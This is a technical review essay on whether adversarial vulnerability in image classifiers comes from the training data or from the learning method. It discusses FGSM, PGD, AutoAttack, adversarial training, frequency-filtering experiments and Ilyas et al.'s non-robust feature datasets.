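# Does the data distribution determine adversarial vulnerability? Dataset generality and feature reliance in image classifiers

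## The question and the terms needed to test it

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that an image classifier labels it wrongly. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint, carefully computed pattern, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by about one step on the 256-level scale used in ordinary image files, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

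A classifier's adversarial vulnerability could come from its training images, which may contain faint patterns that predict the label and that a tiny change can reverse. It could also come from how the classifier learns, regardless of the images. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Classifiers, features and distributions

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) uses a common classifier, ResNet-50, as its example. ResNet-50 has fifty layers of computation, was trained on a million images, and chooses from 1,000 labels. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one.

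ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter gives a high number wherever the patch under it resembles the filter's pattern. Further layers apply more filters to the resulting maps, pooling layers shrink the maps, and the last layers turn what remains into one score per label. As *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains, the network learns its filters by backpropagation rather than using hand-designed ones. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly.

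A feature is any quantity that a classifier can compute from an image and use to predict the label. A person writes the formula for a hand-crafted feature, such as a histogram that counts how many edges run in each direction. A convolutional network learns its features during training, which fits their formulas to data.

The data distribution gives the probability of every pair of image x and label y. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes it as 𝒟. A dataset is a sample from this distribution. Photographs of dogs posted online by their owners and those taken in a veterinary clinic come from different distributions, even if every label is right. Standard training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over the sample. The loss grows as the network's score for the right label falls.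 Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained classifier labels correctly.

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, including 60,000 for training. Each image has 784 pixels, nearly all of which are either ink or blank paper. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. The version of ImageNet usually used to train classifiers has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they are far larger than CIFAR-10's.

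### Budgets and attacks

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a picture of something else, so every test sets a perturbation budget, ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. If the classifier correctly labels an image x as c, then another image z is adversarial when it is a valid image, its distance from x is at most ε, and the classifier gives its highest score to a label other than c. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the budget.

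Researchers mostly use two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets a red value of 120 move anywhere between 112 and 128, and lets every other value in the image move just as far at the same time. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change, so an attacker who changes more values must change each one less. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 steps in one value or about 2.3 steps in all of them. Moving all of them by 8 steps would require an ℓ2 budget of 1.74.

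The quickest standard attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

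Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter by considering a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by εmn. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights have equal size, they typically shift the score by less than 2m. On this account, commonly trained networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and any input with enough pixels will expose the vulnerability. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by measuring where a network is linear. An image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. This rules out the strict form of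 the explanation, but the arithmetic can still apply more loosely, since a function with many linear pieces can increase steadily across them.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and S is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Repeating the step strengthens the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

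PGD can still overestimate a classifier's robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its labels, but it can make the usual training loss so flat that the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It combines two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that ignores rescaling; FAB, which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a stronger attack may always exist. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*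 (2026) lists recent ImageNet classifiers that still score 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD, at a budget of 4/255.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the target's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different classifier and applies it to the target. A network's accuracy can differ by tens of percentage points between the two types of attack. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box attack kept 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy of it, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with standard training. That last figure is only 1.3 points below its 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images.

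Transfer is also one of the oldest reasons to suspect that the data cause adversarial vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that one altered image often fools networks with different architectures, or networks trained on disjoint sets of images, and that these networks often give it the same wrong label. They hypothesised that the networks all come to resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. But the networks had similar training methods as well as similar data, so transfer alone doesn't show which of the two caused their common mistakes.

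The main defence is adversarial training, which fits the classifier to images attacked afresh during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimum and adjusts the weights θ to keep that worst-case loss low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images.

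Robust models resist many adversarial attacks but are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifiers. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to test CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, and ImageNet models at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The 98 robust models in that track average 53.44% robust accuracy.

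### Three readings of the claim

The min-max formula contains the distribution 𝒟, a family of networks over which θ ranges, and a training rule. "The data determine vulnerability" can mean at least three things, depending on how much of the vulnerability 𝒟 explains by itself.

On the ceiling reading, the distribution limits every possible classifier, including those nobody has built. Write the best achievable robust accuracy as

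$$R^{*}(\mathcal{D},\varepsilon) = \max_{f}\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S\big]$$

where f ranges over all functions from images to labels. If the classes lie so close together that a permitted change turns a real member of one into a real member of another, R* is low and no cleverness in training will raise it. Failed networks are weak evidence for such a ceiling. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a robust function, and that nothing guarantees that training will find it. Establishing a ceiling takes a proof about all classifiers. Refuting a proposed one takes a single classifier that beats it, with a guarantee that covers every allowed change, because an attack that fails does not show that all attacks would.

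People are the obvious candidates for that classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that its human participants averaged 90.46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, well above any figure on the leaderboard. The study also judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled its best network to be invalid, so perturbations within the budget do not always preserve the true label. However, the 90.46% figure does not measure R*. The attacks were computed against a network, so they were only transfer attacks on the participants, and nobody knows how to compute a white-box attack on a person.

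On the more modest selection reading, robust classifiers may well exist for the distribution, but a given training method learns a fragile one from its samples because the fragile features happen to predict the labels. The right comparison here changes the data while keeping the architecture, training rule, budget and attack the same, so that any change in robust accuracy is due to the data. The experimenter must still decide which test images to attack. Attacking the original ones mixes vulnerability with distribution shift, the mismatch between training and test images. Attacking images altered in the same way as the training set avoids that, but the same ε may then be a larger or smaller change relative to what distinguishes the classes.

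The reverse comparison keeps the data and changes the learner, for example by using adversarial training or a different network size. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training gave every image the same label, although standard training on the same images had made them accurate. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, using a network with randomness built into its computation. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, so the figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28%. Results like these rule out the claim that a dataset fixes robust accuracy no matter what learns from it, but they leave open how much the data affect robust accuracy once the learner is fixed.

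On the interaction reading, that question has no single answer, because the effect of the data depends on the architecture and the training. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, argues for a link of this kind: deep networks have a strong built-in tendency to ignore directions in the data that do not help to separate the classes, and adversarial training exploits that tendency. Testing for an interaction takes at least two datasets and two learners, in all four combinations. With A(d, l) for the robust accuracy of learner l on dataset d, the quantity of interest is

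$$\big[A(d_1,l_1)-A(d_2,l_1)\big]-\big[A(d_1,l_2)-A(d_2,l_2)\big]$$

A value near zero means that swapping the data has the same effect on both learners. However, standard networks often score close to zero under attack. The MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, for example, fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. If a standard learner scores near zero on both datasets, the difference between its scores vanishes and the data can wrongly appear irrelevant. Using a smaller perturbation budget helps, as does measuring the smallest change that flips each image's predicted label, the other measure that Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) describe in *It Is All About Data*.

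### Why MNIST against CIFAR-10 settles little

Mądry and colleagues used the same adversarial training recipe on the two datasets and got very different results. The data distributions may not explain the difference, because much else changed between the experiments.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 784 grey values, nearly all ink or blank | 3,072 colour values |
| Network | two convolutional layers and a fully connected one | wide residual network |
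| ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 (about 77 steps of 255) | 8/255 (8 steps) |
| Strongest PGD test | 100 steps, 20 random starts | 20 steps |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Robust accuracy was much higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation budget was more than nine times as large. Pixel values may explain much of the gap, because if a pixel is either 0 or 1, rounding it to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 0.5. But MNIST digits are also simpler shapes than CIFAR-10 objects such as frogs, the images have a quarter as many values, and the digits are easier to classify even without an attack. The two scores don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

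Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 removes some of the differences between datasets, but not all. Their photographs are the same size, and RobustBench uses a perturbation limit of 8/255 for both. In Bunzel's averages, robust accuracy is 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% on CIFAR-100. However, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, with fewer training images per class, and the two averages cover different collections of models.

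A better experiment starts from one dataset and changes a single property of it. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most study one property at a time, but that the properties are hard to separate. For instance, reducing the number of values per image should improve robustness, since high dimension tends to hurt it. But the reduction also leaves fewer values in which two classes can differ, so it may bring the classes closer together, which hurts robustness.

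## Filtering the frequencies of test images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, changed the frequencies in a dataset's images while keeping the objects and labels the same. They wanted to explain why convolutional networks do so well on new test images but fail on adversarial examples. They hypothesized that the networks learn surface statistics, which are pixel regularities that predict the label without describing the object. A network can score well by using these regularities because training and test images from one dataset share them, but on this view an adversarial perturbation destroys them.

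### Frequencies and masks

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. Low frequencies have a few broad stripes and capture large areas of light and shade. High frequencies have many narrow stripes and capture edges and fine detail. For a grey image X of height H and width W, the transform gives one complex number for each frequency (k, l):

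$$\mathcal{F}(X)_{k,l} = \sum_{h,\,w} \frac{X_{h,w}}{\sqrt{HW}}\,\exp\!\Big[-2\pi i\Big(\frac{kw}{W}+\frac{lh}{H}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every pixel, with rows h and columns w counted from zero. The size of the resulting number is the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, determines where the stripes fall. The inverse transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, recovers the image exactly. For a colour image, the same calculation runs separately on red, green and blue.

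Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface and have similar brightness, so broad waves account for most of the variation. In natural images, the power (squared strength) at frequency ω falls roughly as

$$P(\omega) \propto \frac{1}{|\omega|^{2-\eta}}$$

where η is a small number that varies with the type of image. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter, and deleting many of the high frequencies still leaves a recognisable picture.

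Jo and Bengio deleted frequencies with two kinds of mask, each a grid of ones and zeros. The radial mask keeps every frequency within a distance r of the lowest one, which they placed at the centre of the grid. The random mask deletes each frequency with probability p, separately for each colour channel c:

$$M_r(i,j) = 1 \;\text{ exactly when }\; \big(i-\tfrac{W}{2}\big)^2+\big(j-\tfrac{H}{2}\big)^2 \le r^2 \qquad\qquad \Pr\big(M_p(c,i,j)=0\big) = p$$

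The filtered image is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(X)\circ M)$, where ∘ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The random mask was drawn once and applied to every image.

Jo and Bengio used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house-number digits. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels, so each channel has 1,024 frequencies. The radial mask had r = 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps 377 of them, and r = 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps 61. The random mask had p = 0.1 for both. They chose these settings so that people could still recognise the objects, though they support this with example images rather than a test of human accuracy. They left out MNIST because its images are mostly blank and filtering made the digits very hard to recognise, so a drop in accuracy could have meant only that the digit was no longer visible.

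### The accuracy gaps

Jo and Bengio trained networks with 92 and 200 layers on one version of each dataset and tested them on all three versions. They also trained networks on the three versions combined. The 200-layer networks had these error rates:

| Training images | CIFAR-10: unfiltered test | radial test | random test | SVHN: unfiltered test | radial test | random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
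| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 1.88% | 8.31% | 2.42% |
| Radial | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 3.56% | 4.90% | 4.77% |
| Random | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 2.95% | 9.85% | 1.96% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.94% | 4.87% | 2.06% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on unfiltered images made about 18 percentage points more errors on radially filtered images than on unfiltered ones. Extra depth did not reduce this gap, which was 20 points with 92 layers. Training on randomly filtered images produced the largest gap, 28 points. Training on all three versions of the images removed most of the extra errors and barely increased errors on unfiltered images.

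### What a drop in accuracy means

The information removed by the filter explains little of the drop in accuracy. The network trained on all three versions has only 7.25% error on the radially filtered CIFAR-10 images, so those images still contain almost everything a network needs to label them. The network trained on unfiltered images makes three times as many errors because it never learned to classify images using only the frequencies the filter keeps.

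The network still labels 77% of the filtered images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so this result doesn't show that it learned nothing about objects. A network could recognise a frog by its outline and still mislabel the filtered image, if its first layer finds outlines with filters tuned to the sharp edges that the radial mask softens. The masks also add artefacts that were not in the training images.

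Networks trained on radially filtered images did slightly better on unfiltered images, on both datasets. This goes against a strict version of the hypothesis, which predicts that they should do worse because networks simply rely on the frequencies of their training images.

Jo and Bengio doubt that training on all three versions teaches a network about objects. They suspect that it gains only a superficial tolerance of the filters it has seen, and they compare this to adversarial training. They may be right, but their experiment can't confirm it. If a drop in accuracy is evidence against object-level concepts, but the absence of a drop after this training isn't evidence for them, then no result could support the view that a network has learned such concepts. Jo and Bengio also accept that comparing the networks with people is unfair, because people have seen a far wider range of lighting,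 viewpoints and obstructions.

A more direct test of reliance keeps only a few frequencies and tests whether the model can still classify the image. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for the roughly 5% of frequencies that best supported each ImageNet class. A ResNet-18 recognised 94% of "window screen" images using only the frequencies chosen for that class, but only 66% of the full images. This is better evidence of reliance on surface statistics than a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images. However, the score does not include false positives, so a filter that made every photograph look like mesh would also score well on window screens.

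High-frequency image statistics can predict labels. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on images containing only their high frequencies. The networks reached 50% accuracy, although the remaining detail is nearly invisible to people. Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalize a network for using this detail.

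The link to adversarial examples is much less certain, since Jo and Bengio did not attack their networks. When Wang and colleagues ran FGSM on ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255, the classes with strong frequency shortcuts kept higher accuracy than the others, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. This is weak evidence because those classes were generally easier even before the attack, and FGSM takes only one step.

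### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Yin and colleagues tested the common assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, which blurring or compression should remove. They computed PGD perturbations and took their Fourier transforms. For a network with standard training, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs.

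They also measured sensitivity to one frequency at a time, by adding a single wave to each test image:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here U is a wave with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. On CIFAR-10 with v = 4, which is eight times the usual ℓ2 budget, the standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who cannot use the high frequencies can therefore find errors at lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues say this is why JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail, fails as a defence.

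In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest removing high frequencies from images to reduce vulnerability. When they did this to CIFAR-10 images already attacked with PGD, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose from zero to a peak of about 40%. The same limitation applies here, because they computed the attack without the filter in place. The 40% is therefore not robust accuracy for a network that includes the filter.

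Which frequencies are most vulnerable depends partly on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, built a version of PGD that attacks only chosen frequencies. It uses the discrete cosine transform D, a relative of the Fourier transform, and a mask M that selects the frequencies:

$$\delta_f = \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\Big(D^{-1}\big(D(\nabla_x L)\circ M\big)\Big)$$

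Restricting ℓ∞ attacks to a frequency band is imperfect because the sign function spreads some low-frequency changes into higher frequencies. With standard training, high-frequency attacks did the most damage on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet, networks were already most responsive to low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training reversed the pattern on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two datasets. The idea that adversarial training moves a network's reliance from high to low frequencies came mostly from experiments on CIFAR-10.

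Maiya and colleagues found the same difference between datasets with another convolutional architecture, with downscaled ImageNet photographs and with ℓ2 attacks. They also trained models on images with some frequencies removed and tested them on unmodified images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. However, these datasets also differ in their number of classes and training images.

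SVHN and CIFAR-10 make a closer comparison, because both have ten classes and images of the same size. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-50 on each, though for different numbers of passes through the data. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient and finding the share of its power at each distance k from the lowest frequency:

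$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} \big|\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)[u,v]\big|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} \big|\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)[u,v]\big|^2}$$

Here r(u,v) is the distance of frequency (u,v) from the centre, rounded to a whole number. The CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies and the SVHN network to low ones. This fits Jo and Bengio's results, in which SVHN had the smaller gap even though its radial mask removed far more.

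The measure also helps explain why perturbations look different between networks. PGD follows the gradient, so its perturbations have much the same mix of frequencies as the gradient. That mix depends on the network under attack and is not a fixed property of adversarial examples.

Architecture, as well as data, affects which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Among ImageNet networks with standard training, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was sensitive to middle and high ones. Chen and colleagues, using different datasets and a different test, found that low and middle frequencies accounted for much of the attack on transformers. The results differ on which frequencies matter for transformers, but the dataset alone can't explain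 either result. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the frequencies of perturbations to both the dataset and the network's own bias.

Models are also vulnerable at frequencies other than those an unrestricted attack mainly uses. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD at 8/255 was highly effective against models that take both images and text, whether it used low frequencies, high frequencies or all of them.

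### Changing which frequencies a network uses

If reliance on certain frequencies causes vulnerability, changing that reliance should change robust accuracy. One way is to train on filtered images. Another is to leave the images alone and penalise the network for being sensitive to the unwanted frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training loss. To push a network towards low frequencies, they used

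$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{k>N/6} P_k$$

where N is the image height and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 image, this discourages sensitivity to anything more than five steps from the lowest frequency.

For low frequencies, the two methods give similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 86.6% with filtered training images and 87.1% with the penalty. For middle frequencies, filtering gives 33.8% and the penalty 90.6%. For high frequencies, the figures are 15.3% and 93.5%. Photographs have so little energy at middle and high frequencies that the filtered images look almost empty. The penalty leaves the training images unchanged and instead changes what the network responds to.

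With the same kind of radial mask as Jo and Bengio's, at r = 11, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 78.1%, a gap close to theirs. The network with the low-frequency penalty had also trained on unfiltered images, but its accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 86.2%. So the training data alone does not determine the gap, though the penalty lowered clean accuracy by almost 8 points.

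Krishnamachari and colleagues tested these networks on filtered and corrupted images but did not report their robust accuracy. They found that PGD perturbations moved to whichever frequencies the penalty had favoured, which suggests that the frequencies an attack perturbs can depend on the network. A preference for low frequencies can also do harm. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, made a network favour low frequencies. The network did better on low-resolution images but lost accuracy faster under random noise spread across all frequencies.

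Robust networks often rely more on low frequencies, but that alone does not make a network robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Like an adversarially trained network, the classifier had low sensitivity to high frequencies. It resisted small perturbations better than a standard network, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

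*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of cause and effect. The study started with networks that earlier work had trained to match human brain activity, which makes them more robust. Among these networks and their controls, the more robust ones relied more on a band of middle frequencies that people use to recognise objects. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Reliance on very low frequencies also correlated with robustness, at 0.87.

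They then tried to produce the same robustness by changing only the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, after scrambling the phases outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training images. Scrambling keeps the strength of every wave but shifts its stripes, so only the chosen band still shows the object. The architecture, training rule, attack and test images stayed the same, which a test of the selection reading requires.

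The networks did shift towards the chosen bands, but their robust accuracy fell or barely improved. Favouring the human band made them less robust under PGD, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further. Favouring low frequencies helped slightly at best, even though it changed the networks' frequency reliance far more than brain matching had. Favouring both bands also left them less robust than ordinary training did. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust. They suggest that the cause may be how a network arranges images of different classes in its internal representation, which their experiment did not manipulate.

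## Training on labels that only a perturbation supports

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used trained networks to determine which information a training image should keep, rather than a rule chosen in advance, such as a frequency filter. They argue that ordinary image datasets contain faint, reversible patterns that predict the label, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

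They tested this by rewriting the CIFAR-10 training set in four ways. In three of the resulting sets, most labels look wrong to a person, but networks trained on them still labelled ordinary photographs far better than chance.

### Useful and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. The researchers scale each feature f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data distribution. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

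$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this still holds after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition even for γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

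A linear feature shows what this depends on. Suppose f measures where an image lies along one direction in pixel space, and the images have a standard deviation of s along that direction. Scaling f to unit variance divides it by s, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of ε can shift f by ε/s. If the feature's usefulness is exactly ρ, an attack reduces it to

$$\rho-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

The feature is therefore non-robust whenever ε is greater than ρs. Fragile features lie along directions in which images vary little overall but still differ by class. High-frequency waves are natural candidates, since photographs have little energy at high frequencies. In a related result, Ilyas and colleagues prove that for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction.

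Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any useful feature lowers the loss. In adversarial training, however, relying on a feature that the attack can reverse raises the loss.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some features whose non-robust part does not predict the label. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one by adding a robust, useful feature to a non-robust, useless one. A network trained on perturbations of such a feature would not learn to label ordinary images, so the experiments are stricter than the definition.

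### Four rewritten training sets

To build the "robustified" set, Ilyas and colleagues took these steps:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its last layer before the class scores turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x).
2. For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. They changed the pixels of the random image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its list of numbers close to that of x:

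$$\min_{x_r}\ \big\|g(x_r)-g(x)\big\|_2$$

4. They stored the resulting image, $x_r$, with the label y.

The random starting image is meant to make any pattern the network ignores useless for predicting y. Those patterns should still come from the starting image, which has no connection to y. This assumes that gradient descent does not change those patterns, which the researchers could not check directly.

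The "non-robust" set was made with the same steps, but with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. These images look mostly like the random images they started from, so their labels appear wrong.

The two relabelled sets use ordinary targeted attacks. For each image x, the researchers chose a target class t and ran 100 steps of PGD against a standard network, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

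$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L(x',t)$$

They then stored the perturbed image with the label t. For the random-label set, they drew t at random from the ten classes. For the shifted-label set, t was always the class after the original one in the list, so every bird had the label "cat". The visible object gives almost no information about the label in the random-label set. In the shifted-label set, the object predicts the label perfectly, but a network that learned to predict labels this way would call every bird a cat and score 0% on the original test images.

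They trained a new network on each set with standard training and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 images:

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, with adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
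| Random-label | 63.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | not reported | not reported |

On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, the random-label set gave 87.9% clean accuracy and the shifted-label set 64.4%.

### What follows from the four sets

The shifted-label result is the strongest evidence that standard attacks alter real features of the data. The network's 43.7% accuracy had to come from the perturbations, because a network that relied on the visible objects would have learned the wrong labels. It gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images. With perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network instead, a new network's accuracy on the true labels fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test images. The useful information was therefore in the perturbations computed on the standard network.

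The random-label result is weaker evidence, because a small perturbation can also slightly change a robust feature. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a small new correlation, and a network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy on a random-label set. This cannot explain the result on the shifted-label set, where a small perturbation cannot reverse the robust features' correlation with the wrong label.

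Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the effect does not require perturbations. He trained a network on unmodified images that all had wrong labels, and it still classified the original test set with some success. He treats training on the relabelled sets as a special case of learning from another model's errors. For example, if a model labels a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green, a new network can learn the link between green and frogs from that error. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this restates their own hypothesis, because the new network can only do well on real photographs if the old one's errors came from patterns that predict labels there. That reply seems right, but it also means the experiment reveals only the features that some network has already learned.

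The robustified set supports the selection reading. With the same standard training, changing the images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at a budget of 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different attack loss, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Standard training therefore does not always produce a highly vulnerable network, since the outcome also depends on the images. The result is not evidence of a ceiling on robustness, because adversarial training on the original images does far better.

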